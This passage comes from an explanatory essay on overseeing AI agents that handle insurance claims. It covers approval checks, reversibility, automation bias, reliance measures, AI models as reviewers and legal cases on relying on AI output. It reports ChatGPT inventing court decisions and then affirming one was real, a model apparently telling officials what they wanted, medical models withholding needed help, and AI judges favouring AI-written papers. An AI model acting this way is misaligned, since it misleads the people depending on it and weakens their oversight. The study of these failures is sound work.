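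The stricter system stops working when its database does, and it refused more than nine in ten requests during the database crashes. It could handle about 58.5 decisions a second for each customer, far more than an insurer with thousands of claims a year needs. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and wrote both the system and the program that checked it.

By default, Shaw's product lets an action go ahead when the system does not respond, and records the gap. An insurer would have to change that setting for payments. The log also lists decisions rather than completed payments, and in 287 cases the decision it recorded never reached the program that had asked for it.

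The insurer has to look at the result to find out what happened. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the changes someone approved with the changes an action made. In its example, an agent makes an approved change, marking an invoice as paid, but the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. The paper's software cancels both changes before they become permanent. It preserved all the correct actions in 206 business tasks and blocked all the incorrect ones the researchers tried.

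A bank transfer is harder because the insurer cannot cancel it after inspecting the result. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the insurer doesn't know whether it has paid, and trying again could pay the claimant twice. Zhang and colleagues' software labels such a result undetermined and stops all further automatic steps.

### Stricter checks for actions that are harder to undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if another action restores the earlier state exactly. An action is compensable if no exact reversal exists but the agent can reach an acceptable state, and irreversible if no compensation exists or compensation costs too much. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses twelve classes, and treats drafting an email as fully reversible, blocking a bank card as partially reversible, and executing a payment as irreversible.

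In Bhadane and colleagues' design, the class matters only when some doubt remains. If evidence or authority is missing, the controller holds back even an easily reversed action. If the file is complete but the photographs only loosely support the agent's description of the damage, the controller may let the agent book an inspection, which the insurer can cancel. It must refer a payment to a person for review. This fits the cost-based rule for review, under which a larger unrecoverable loss requires a higher confidence score.

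Other designs require approval for different sets of actions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes and by default requires approval for the three that are hardest to undo. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

Whoever assigns the classes should consider the consequences of an action as well as the command that performs it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a file on one's own computer does not retract a version already published. A payout can be easy to correct if it was too low but hard to correct if it was too high. If the insurer pays $4,800 when it owes $7,200, it can send another $2,400, but if it owes only $3,900, it has to persuade the claimant to return $900.

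Reversibility is also different from severity. An office can restore a benefit it stopped by mistake, but the recipient may have lost her home in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* therefore treats reversibility as a supplement to checks on severity and authority.

Sometimes an organisation can make the action easier to undo. If the insurer could cancel a transfer up to a day after sending it, an estimate that arrived that afternoon would still be in time. A short cancellation period may cost less than having a person review every payment.

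### Delay, extra reviews and upkeep

The automatic checks take little time. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Wang (2026) tried to shorten the final check in *ZeroGate* by obtaining approvals in advance. With one request at a time, 95% of the final checks finished within 11 milliseconds, down from 25. But the average time for the whole process rose from 53 milliseconds to more than four seconds because the approved actions had to wait in a batch. Early approval also leaves more time for the facts to change. Wang notes that matching fingerprints show that two stored records agree, but not that either is current.

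Human review adds much more delay. In the 42-case replay, the controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions (32.6%) to a person, compared with 5 (11.6%) for the system that never rechecked. Most of the cases contained a failure, so ordinary work should need fewer escalations. One clean case had to wait for a new decision because its amount had changed, even though it was still within the same limit. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that if a system sends reviewers too many harmless cases, teams may bypass it or approve everything mechanically.

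An insurer might try to save work by reusing earlier approvals for identical cases. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 271,035 recorded decisions about computer code, translations and writing suggestions. Their software reused a decision only if the relevant details matched exactly. This avoided 0.9% of reviews for code and 72% for writing suggestions, but in about 38% of those writing cases the person had decided differently.

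They then added rules that let some low-risk cases skip review. For code, a rule about changes to documentation raised the share of avoided reviews to 8.5%, and the software disagreed with the recorded decision in only about 1% of those. For short, low-risk translations, it disagreed in about 63% of the cases the new rule let through. A disagreement is not necessarily a mistake, since two reviewers might also disagree. But an insurer should test any such rule on its own past claims before using it for payments.

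Someone has to decide which facts can cancel an approval and keep the list of them current. If the list is too long, trivial changes will cause delays. Bhadane and colleagues tested five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each. A version of the controller that reacted to every change made 74 new decisions and cancelled five approvals for no reason. The version that tracked only the listed facts made no new decisions and cancelled no approvals. If the list is too short, a stale approval will survive. The insurer has to update the list whenever it changes a limit, adds a type of policy or starts to accept a new kind of document.

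Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest introducing such a system gradually. At first it would only record what the agent does. It would then make decisions without enforcing them while people examine the disagreements. Finally, the insurer would turn on enforcement, starting with the simplest cases. The insurer would also learn how many reviews the rules generate before anyone has to wait for one.

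### A complete file can still lead to a wrong decision

None of these systems can establish that a well-supported judgement is right. If the software that reads documents mistakes $1,800 for $4,800, the log will record the wrong figure as fact, and the controller will produce the same wrong decision every time it runs. A signature proves that the garage sent the estimate, but not that it measured the damage correctly. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their own design can show that an approval followed the rules and covered the recorded evidence, but that the reviewer or the rule may still have been wrong.

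An additional rule or source can catch some errors of this kind. For example, comparing the amount in the log with a second reading of the estimate could catch the misread figure. Other questions require judgement even when the file is complete. Suppose the photographs of the car are consistent with both hail and an earlier collision, and the agent concludes that hail caused the dents. The file has the required documents, their sources are known and nothing in them contradicts the conclusion. An experienced assessor might still reject it after looking at the shape of the dents. Bhadane and colleagues leave questions like this to human reviewers, so the result depends on how well the reviewer examines the claim.

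## How much does a reviewer's approval add?

A senior handler's approval authorizes the payment, because the insurer's rules let her, but not the agent, commit $7,200. Her approval may also be evidence that the figure is right. If she clicks "approve" without opening the file, the payment is still authorized, but the insurer learns nothing about whether the figure is right.

The evidence depends on how often she approves right figures and how often she approves wrong ones. Suppose the model is right on 90% of claims, and she approves a share *a* of the right figures and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The share of approved figures that are right is

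0.9*a* / (0.9*a* + 0.1*b*)

| Reviewer | Right figures approved | Wrong figures approved | Approved figures that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Catches half the errors | 98% | 50% | 94.6% |
| Catches nine errors in ten | 98% | 10% | 98.9% |

Whenever *a* equals *b*, the answer stays at 90%. A reviewer who rejected half of all claims at random would look much stricter than one who approves everything, but her approval would add no more. The insurer therefore needs to know both rates, and experiments on people who work with AI advice give some idea of what they might be.

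### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it leads to. A handler makes an error of commission when she pays a wrong figure because the model proposed it. She makes an error of omission when she misses a forged invoice because the model did not flag it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey traced the problem to limited attention. People are most likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to do.

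*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured errors of commission among medical experts who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. The experts gave their own estimate, saw the AI's, and could then revise theirs. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, a net increase of nine errors. Time pressure did not make errors of commission more frequent, but it was associated with larger ones.

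The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate at which experts gave in to wrong advice is higher. It would be 38% if the AI contradicted a right answer in 100 cases, and about 13% if it did so in 300.

Reviewers also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with West Point cadets. The public followed wrong advice in 143 instances (9.0%) and the cadets in 20 (3.9%). Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to follow correct advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it can't show how many problems either group would have missed if the AI had said nothing.

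The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An insurer adds the same kind of extra work if a handler can approve with one click but has to fill in a form to reject.

Most participants in such experiments are not professionals doing their own job. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check carefully because wrong answers had no consequences for them. These findings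 offer an insurer some reassurance, though the tumour study shows that experts can also lose more than they gain from advice.

### Two reviewers who each accept 80%

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate these tendencies. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes both. Each requires people to answer alone, then answer again after seeing the AI's advice.

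- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's right answer, out of all those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person kept a right answer, out of all those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A person who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

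Guo and colleagues object to grading people only against the correct answers, because this can produce contradictory diagnoses. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow its advice too little. But most of the teams' errors come from following wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much. Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker, who would also follow some wrong advice because nothing in the case would reveal that it was wrong.

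In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, the handler's own figure always differs from the model's, and exactly one of the two is right each time. In 80 claims the file contains a single repair estimate, and the model is right on 60 of them. In the other 20 the estimates conflict, and the model is right on only 5. Always following the model gives 65 correct payouts. If the number of estimates is the only useful clue, the best policy is to follow the model on the first 80 and overrule it on the other 20, which gives 60 + 15 = 75 correct payouts.

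Three handlers each review such a set. Dana uses the best policy. Lee also accepts 80 figures but ignores whether the estimates conflict. Kim accepts all 100.

| | Dana | Lee | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's figures accepted | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Correct payouts | 75 | 59 | 65 |
| Relative AI reliance | 92% (60 of 65) | 80% (52 of 65) | 100% (65 of 65) |
| Relative self-reliance | 43% (15 of 35) | 20% (7 of 35) | 0% (0 of 35) |
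| Reliance loss | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

The last two rows are Guo and colleagues' measures. They call the best possible score *R*, here 75, and the score from always using the better single source the baseline, here 65. The difference, Δ, is 10. *B* is the reviewer's actual score, and *R*ᵐ is the best score that anyone could reach while accepting the model's figure as often as this reviewer does. Then

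reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely. Kim accepts everything, which limits her score to at most 65, so her reliance loss is (75 − 65) / 10 = 1.0. Discrimination loss comes from following the model on the wrong occasions. Lee accepts exactly the right number and could have scored 75, but he scores 59, so his discrimination loss is (75 − 59) / 10 = 1.6.

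A log that recorded only totals would show Dana and Lee as identical. But Dana's reviews lead to ten more correct payouts than the model alone, while Lee's lead to six fewer. The insurer would do better with no reviewer than with Lee, even though he overrules the model 20 times and looks far more independent than Kim.

The gap can be even wider. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider a model that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows seven of its recommendations and overrides three. All ten final decisions are right if the person overrides the three wrong recommendations, but only four are right if the person overrides three correct ones.

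The remedies also differ. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone who misjudges how often the AI is right may need to see its accuracy figures. Someone who knows the accuracy but still relies on the AI in the wrong cases may need a stronger incentive or a clearer display. Lee's display, for example, could mark the files in which estimates conflict.

Dana's relative self-reliance is only 43% because she followed the model on 20 single-estimate claims where her own figure was right. She could not have known from the files that she was right, but the score counts those claims against her, as any outcome grading would. A manager who used the score as a target would push her to overrule the model more often, and she would make more mistakes.

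All these measures require the reviewer's own answer and, eventually, the correct answer. In most approval pipelines, the reviewer sees the model's proposal straight away and never records her own answer. An insurer could still collect both answers for a sample of old claims.

A simple count of acceptances is also inadequate when people and models produce work together over several hours. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate how many steps a task would have taken without the tool (*m*) and count how many it took with it (*n*). Their score is (*m* − *n*) / *m*, so a task that takes six steps instead of ten scores 0.4. They gave 40 experienced developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application. The score averaged 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four, and the developers with less time reused more of the AI's output directly. The groups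 did not differ significantly in the share of AI-written code they kept or in the mental effort they reported.

Developers with higher scores generally understood their finished code less well. But some with fairly high scores understood it well, because they had used the AI to learn about the parts that were new to them. Heavy use alone therefore does not show that someone can no longer judge the work.

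### Explanations that let people check

Reviewers may approve an output because they can't tell that it is wrong. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer. They illustrate this with a maze. If a model's answer is only that a path exists, the user has to solve the maze to check it, but if the model draws the path, the user can follow the line in a few seconds.

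They tabulated 29 tasks from earlier studies and checked whether people with AI explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. In five tasks the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and the team did better in all five. In the other 24 it did not, and the team did better in only three. In those three, people did just as well with the AI's answer and a confidence score as with the explanation. Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which features or words had influenced the model, which may help an engineer find a fault in it but doesn't tell a user whether a particular answer is right.

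Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, having also proposed the theory, and there were only five successes. But later results mostly agree with them. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared plain AI advice with advice that came with one of three kinds of explanation: highlights of the features that had influenced the model, similar examples, or both. None improved any form of reliance. Explanations with examples seemed to make the model easier to understand, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong advice.

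The study by Schemmer and colleagues was more favourable to explanations. According to Casolin and colleagues, it found that highlighting features raised relative AI reliance, meaning that people accepted right advice more often, but made no significant difference to relative self-reliance, meaning how often they rejected wrong advice. Results were also mixed in Raees and Papangelis's review, where various interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

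Schoeffer and colleagues warn that if a model is usually right, an explanation can raise accuracy just by leading people to accept more of the model's advice. This is why Kim does better than Lee. An insurer that tested an explanation and saw accuracy rise from 59% to 65% might conclude that its handlers had become better at finding errors, when they had in fact stopped looking for them.

Explanations designed for checking have done better, though they don't remove the problem. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft, report three such results:

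- When a model criticised its own summaries, people found 50% more of the mistakes in them.
- In a fact-checking task, people saw the case for and against each claim. Where a one-sided explanation would have been wrong, this raised their accuracy by about 20%.
- Relevant background facts reduced people's agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%.

In the last study, people given background information still agreed with nearly half of the wrong answers. The information also made them more confident in their own judgement, even when it was false. These experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and current models write more convincing explanations for both right and wrong answers.

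People also have to think checking is worth the effort. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and others, in which people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation was easy to use, and used explanations more when a good result earned them more. For the $4,800 claim, the most useful explanation is probably a link to the total in the estimate, shown beside the registration numbers of the car in the estimate and the car on the policy. A paragraph explaining why the amount seemed reasonable would take longer to read and would not reveal that the estimate is for the wrong car.

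Even a good explanation may let a reviewer check only one kind of answer. Fok and Weld point out that a faulty path through a maze does not prove that no path exists. Similarly, a link to the estimate lets the handler confirm the total, but it doesn't show whether a later estimate has arrived.

### Can a model be the reviewer?

An AI reviewer can read every file in full, never has a queue, and costs less than $60 a claim. But it can share the weaknesses of the model it reviews. The evidence so far comes mostly from research and medicine, not insurance.

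*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where usually no proof or test settles the matter. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. In the final test, the model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. In every pair, one proposal scored at least two points higher and the researchers were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

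Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, but both scored near chance. General ability may therefore be a poor predictor of this kind of judgement.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable had little opportunity to think and no web search. The commenter doubted that the researchers or Fable could form a considered opinion under those conditions. The test also measures agreement with the researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

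A second concern is that models may favour their own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. The tests did not cover reviewing other people's work, but a model that falls short of a standard may also be poor at judging whether others have met it.

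Models may also favour work written by AI. *LLM-REVal* (2025) tested this in simulated peer review, where three models reviewed matched pairs of research papers, one written by people and one by AI. All three gave the AI papers higher scores. GPT-5.5, for example, gave them an average of 5.77, compared with 5.44 for the human papers. The AI papers might have been better, so the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the scores most favoured the AI paper and had two people judge each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10. This sample is too small to show that the human papers were better, but it doesn't support the models' strong preference for the AI papers in these pairs. A model that favours AI writing would be a poor judge of whether a handler's correction improves an AI draft.

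In medicine, AI judges have disagreed with doctors in both directions. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether models harm patients by withholding help. As Karnatak and colleagues describe it, six models each answered 60 clinical scenarios ten times, giving 3,600 responses. An AI judge and a physician rated the harm from what the responses left out. The judge gave a harm score of zero to 73% of the responses that the physician considered harmful. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.045, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An organisation that relied on this judge would have passed most of the harmful refusals as suitably cautious.

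*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) found the opposite error. It examined the decisions that models made on the way to a diagnosis, such as which test to order. The AI judge rated 50.0% of them potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the standard set by clinicians. The clinicians gave a lower severity rating to 71.0% of the decisions that the judge rated most severe. The judge and the clinicians agreed more on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (a kappa of 0.54) than on whether a decision was unsafe (0.21). The clinicians also agreed with one another least about harm, so part of the gap reflects how hard harm is to assess.

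To correct for these errors, a hospital would have to compare each AI judge with the hospital's own clinicians on the kind of harm it cares about. Making every judge stricter would not work, because the second judge was already too strict. An AI reviewer is easier to justify when the question is narrow and somebody can check the answer. For example, the insurer could have a second model compare registration numbers on thousands of estimates, and could find out in an afternoon how often the model gets them wrong.

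### What an approval needs behind it

An approval can be evidence only about what the reviewer had a chance to see. If the handler's screen shows only the agent's summary and an amount, she can't tell whether the estimate is for the right car. The insurer can require her to open the estimate and can record whether she did. If she never opened it, the insurer knows she didn't check it, though opening it doesn't prove she read it.

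A reviewer also needs enough time. A handler who approves 120 insurance claims in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If it takes six minutes to compare the estimate, the policy and the photographs, she can do this for at most 80 claims. The insurer then has to choose which claims get the full check, and should not count the other approvals as full checks.

It is hard to judge a handler's competence from her job title. The insurer can measure it by planting errors and counting how many she catches, as long as it also counts how many correct figures she rejects. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Pooling several handlers' results would give an answer sooner, but could hide the results of a handler like Lee.

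A second approval adds most when the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss half of all errors and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the errors get past both. If the second misses everything the first misses, half still get through and the second review adds nothing. Two copies of the same model are likely to be closer to the second case, and so is a handler who sees that a respected colleague has already approved the figure. For the same reason, a review adds more when it is independent of the model that produced the figure. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. A handler could enter her own figure before the screen shows the model's, at least on the largest claims. This takes longer, but it also records the initial answers needed to measure reliance.

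Finally, the insurer should record disagreements, including those that reviewers later resolve. In *TASTE*, four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed with those in the other pair 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 68% for preferences they were strongly confident in. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A log of final approvals alone would hide this difference, which matters because a misreading calls for a clearer file and a real dispute may call for a more senior reviewer.

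It can also be informative when a reviewer never disagrees. Suppose 5% of the model's figures are wrong and a handler has approved 500 in a row. She has probably approved about 25 wrong ones, since the chance that she received none is less than one in a hundred billion. But if only one figure in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would also approve all 500 about 60% of the time, so the insurer would have to plant errors to find out whether she is checking.

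## What do courts, professions and regulators ask of someone who relied?

Courts usually examine reliance after a loss, when a judge has to decide whether someone who acted on a false statement can recover the money. American judges developed two standards for this long before AI, mostly in fraud cases.

### Justifiable and reasonable reliance

Reliance is reasonable if an ordinary careful person in the same position would have relied. Justifiable reliance is a lower standard. It depends on what the particular person who relied knew and could see, and they did not have to investigate unless something gave them reason to.

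The US Supreme Court chose between the two in *Field v. Mans* (1995). William and Norinne Field had sold property to a company controlled by Philip Mans, who personally guaranteed $187,500 of the price. The whole debt would fall due if the company transferred the property without the Fields' consent. The day after the company did so, Mans wrote to ask the Fields to waive their right to call in the debt, without mentioning the transfer. He later filed for bankruptcy, which cancels most debts but not those arising from fraud. The lower courts refused to apply the fraud exception because a reasonable person would have checked the property register. The Supreme Court held that the Fields only had to show justifiable reliance, and sent the case back.

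It took this standard from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under the Restatement, a buyer of land may rely on the seller's false statement that nobody else has a claim to it, even if the buyer could have learned the truth by walking across the street to the land office. But nobody may rely on a statement that is obviously false. In the standard example, someone who buys a one-eyed horse sold as sound cannot complain if they saw the horse before paying. What counts as obvious depends on the person, so a horse dealer has to notice more than a novice. A person who comes across a sign of deception must investigate before relying further on the statement.

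An insurer could justifiably rely on a garage's estimate without sending an assessor, even if the garage had deliberately inflated it. The insurer could not do so if the estimate had another car's registration number at the top, because a glance would have revealed the problem. American bankruptcy law keeps the stricter standard for some statements. A lender who relied on a borrower's false written account of their finances must show that the reliance was reasonable.

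### When the statement comes from a model

Parts of this apply well to AI. A handler does not have to investigate every output, but she must respond to what she notices, and an experienced handler should notice more. If the file contains an obvious mismatch, she cannot claim to have relied justifiably, however good the model's record is.

However, the low standard exists to protect people from deceit, and courts excuse a victim's carelessness because the liar should not profit from it. That reason doesn't apply to a model that misreads an estimate, because the model has no intention to deceive. The Restatement has separate rules for businesses that carelessly give others false information. Under those rules, a recipient who relied carelessly can lose the claim, though many states now reduce the damages instead. The law on honest mistakes is therefore closer to requiring reasonable reliance,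 which seems the better starting point for AI.

The old cases also mostly divide a loss between the speaker and the person who relied. But if an insurer wrongly refuses a claim because of a model's output, the loss falls on a claimant who never relied on the model. Justifiable reliance might help the insurer sue the company that sold it the model, but it is no defence against the claimant.

It is also unclear what counts as a warning sign. An invented court decision can look exactly like a real one. But lawyers have by now heard that chatbots invent cases, and that could count as a standing warning about every citation a chatbot produces.

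The analogy works best when a company's chatbot gives information to someone outside the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page on the site correctly stated that he could not. A Canadian tribunal found it reasonable for him to rely on the chatbot, since he had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. It ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

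### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York in 2019. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because he had filed it too late. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers replied with a brief that cited several earlier decisions in his favour. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had researched and written the brief with ChatGPT, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca checked its style but read none of the cases.

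Six of the decisions did not exist. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find them, and in April the judge ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for them, and the lawyers filed the text it generated. One opinion, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over a man's death and turned into another man's complaint about a missed flight. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and the reply was yes. He later told the court he had not realised ChatGPT could invent decisions.

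In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers for failing to check their filing and for standing by the cases after their opponent and the court questioned the citations. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March.

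Under the standard in the fraud cases, Schwartz might have had some excuse on 1 March, because few lawyers then knew that chatbots invented cases. But a lawyer who signs a brief owes the court a reasonable inquiry even without a warning sign. After Avianca's reply, Schwartz also had an explicit warning. Asking ChatGPT about *Varghese* did not count as investigating it, because the answer came from the same source as the doubtful case. LoDuca was entitled to sign the brief, but signing made him responsible for cases he had not read.

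### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded. Scholarly associations and authors sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge, McMahon (2026), reconstructed in detail how officials had turned AI outputs into decisions.

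President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff rated their grants for any connection with DEI. Justin Fox, an official of the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then pasted short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked "not applicable" into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual reply of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then a brief explanation.

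This design made "yes" a likely answer:

- With "relate at all", the faintest connection was enough.
- Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.
- The reply could not be "unclear", and 120 characters leave room for about twenty words of reasoning.
- The descriptions were brief summaries. Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read any of the applications.

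ChatGPT's replies linked DEI to an edition of ancient Roman laws, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons it inferred the officials wanted. That is possible, but the prompt's wording alone could explain many of these answers.

She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed the replies. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. The officials gave the explanations to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, in a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", and nobody told him where they came from. He objected that some of them showed no connection with DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him, and he conceded in an email that "it's your decision". DOGE staff then sent the termination notices over his typed signature.

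McMahon ruled against the government in May 2026 on three grounds. First, it had violated the First Amendment when it penalised grantees for their viewpoint and their supposed association with the previous administration. Second, it had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection when it sorted projects by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, partly through keyword searches for terms such as "tribal" and "gay". Third, Congress had given authority over the grants to NEH's chairperson and none to DOGE. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she permanently barred the government from giving any effect to the terminations.

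The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon saw no distinction between ChatGPT and the government, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers.

The government would have lost even if every label had been accurate. McMahon ridiculed the incoherent labels, but held that the government could not cancel even correctly labelled grants for expressing a DEI viewpoint. *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, from the law firm Sidley, advises companies to control who writes prompts and to document real human review. The advice is sensible, but the ruling creates no general duty to follow it. The lack of review mattered mainly because it showed that the officials had adopted ChatGPT's reasons as their own.

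Sidley also warns that prompts and outputs can become evidence. The government first produced 27 documents, none mentioning AI. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more, including material on the use of ChatGPT.

### Verification in proportion to tool and task

The American Bar Association (ABA) addressed lawyers' use of generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Lawyers should understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verify its output, but how much they verify depends on the tool and the task. Earlier testing can justify checking less. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many contracts need not reread them all if she has compared the summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found them accurate.

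It is hard for her to know when she has tested enough. If she checks 20 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. That rate may be acceptable for a first look at a company's contracts, but hardly for a list of every contract that forbids a merger. She also can't infer much from her test about longer documents or a later version of the tool.

New York adopted a model rule in 2026 under which anyone who signs a court document certifies that they have carefully reviewed any AI-assisted text. Individual judges can choose to apply the rule, which then also covers people without a lawyer. Bar committees recommend training, checklists and written policies. Williams, who works for the New York courts, objects that lawyers have almost no evidence about where AI tools fail, and that such procedures often take the place of that evidence. In *Withers v. City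 of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case, a firm's written policy required independent verification, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material.

In July 2026 Williams proposed that computer scientists and lawyers measure three things for each legal task: how often a tool makes a given error, how serious the error is, and how likely a reviewer is to catch it. Suppose that in every 1,000 citations a tool invents 20 cases and misstates what 10 real ones decided. A quick check catches 19 of the invented cases but only 4 of the misstated ones, so one invented case and six misstated ones remain. The lawyer should spend her extra time reading the cases, even though the tool invents cases more often than it misstates them. Magesh and colleagues' tests of legal research tools measured how often errors occurred, but not how serious or detectable they were.

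Part of legal practice already works like this. In large lawsuits, software searches millions of documents for those the parties must disclose. Lawyers estimate from a sample what share of the relevant documents it found, and courts have accepted this method for over a decade. It works because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. Williams concedes that a drafted brief has none of these advantages. No error rate, however low, excuses an invented case the lawyer could have looked up in a minute. Measurements would be more useful for errors that review cannot easily find, such as the omission of a controlling decision, which the lawyer has to repeat the research to find.

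### The validity case

Suppose an insurer's model predicts well which claims its investigators will label fraudulent. The insurer might treat a high score as proof that the claimant lied, and refuse to pay. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that regulators should examine each such step separately. They propose that an organisation write a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence for every consequential claim it bases on a model's output. It has seven questions, applied here to the fraud score:

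| Question | What the insurer would have to settle |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | Whether it is saying that this person lied, or only that the claim resembles earlier suspicious ones |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Whether past "fraud" labels record proven fraud or an investigator's opinion |
| What could undermine the inference? | Whether investigators looked harder in some streets than in others |
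| Why does the evidence apply here? | Whether the tests included hail claims like this one |
| What reliance is justified? | Whether the score supports a refusal or only a closer look |
| Who must answer a challenge? | Who can set the score aside and correct the decision |
| When must reliance change? | Which events require new tests, and who can suspend the model |

More data will not always answer the third question. Let *o* stand for what the records show and *z* for what they leave hidden. Then

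*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) *q*(*z* | *o*)

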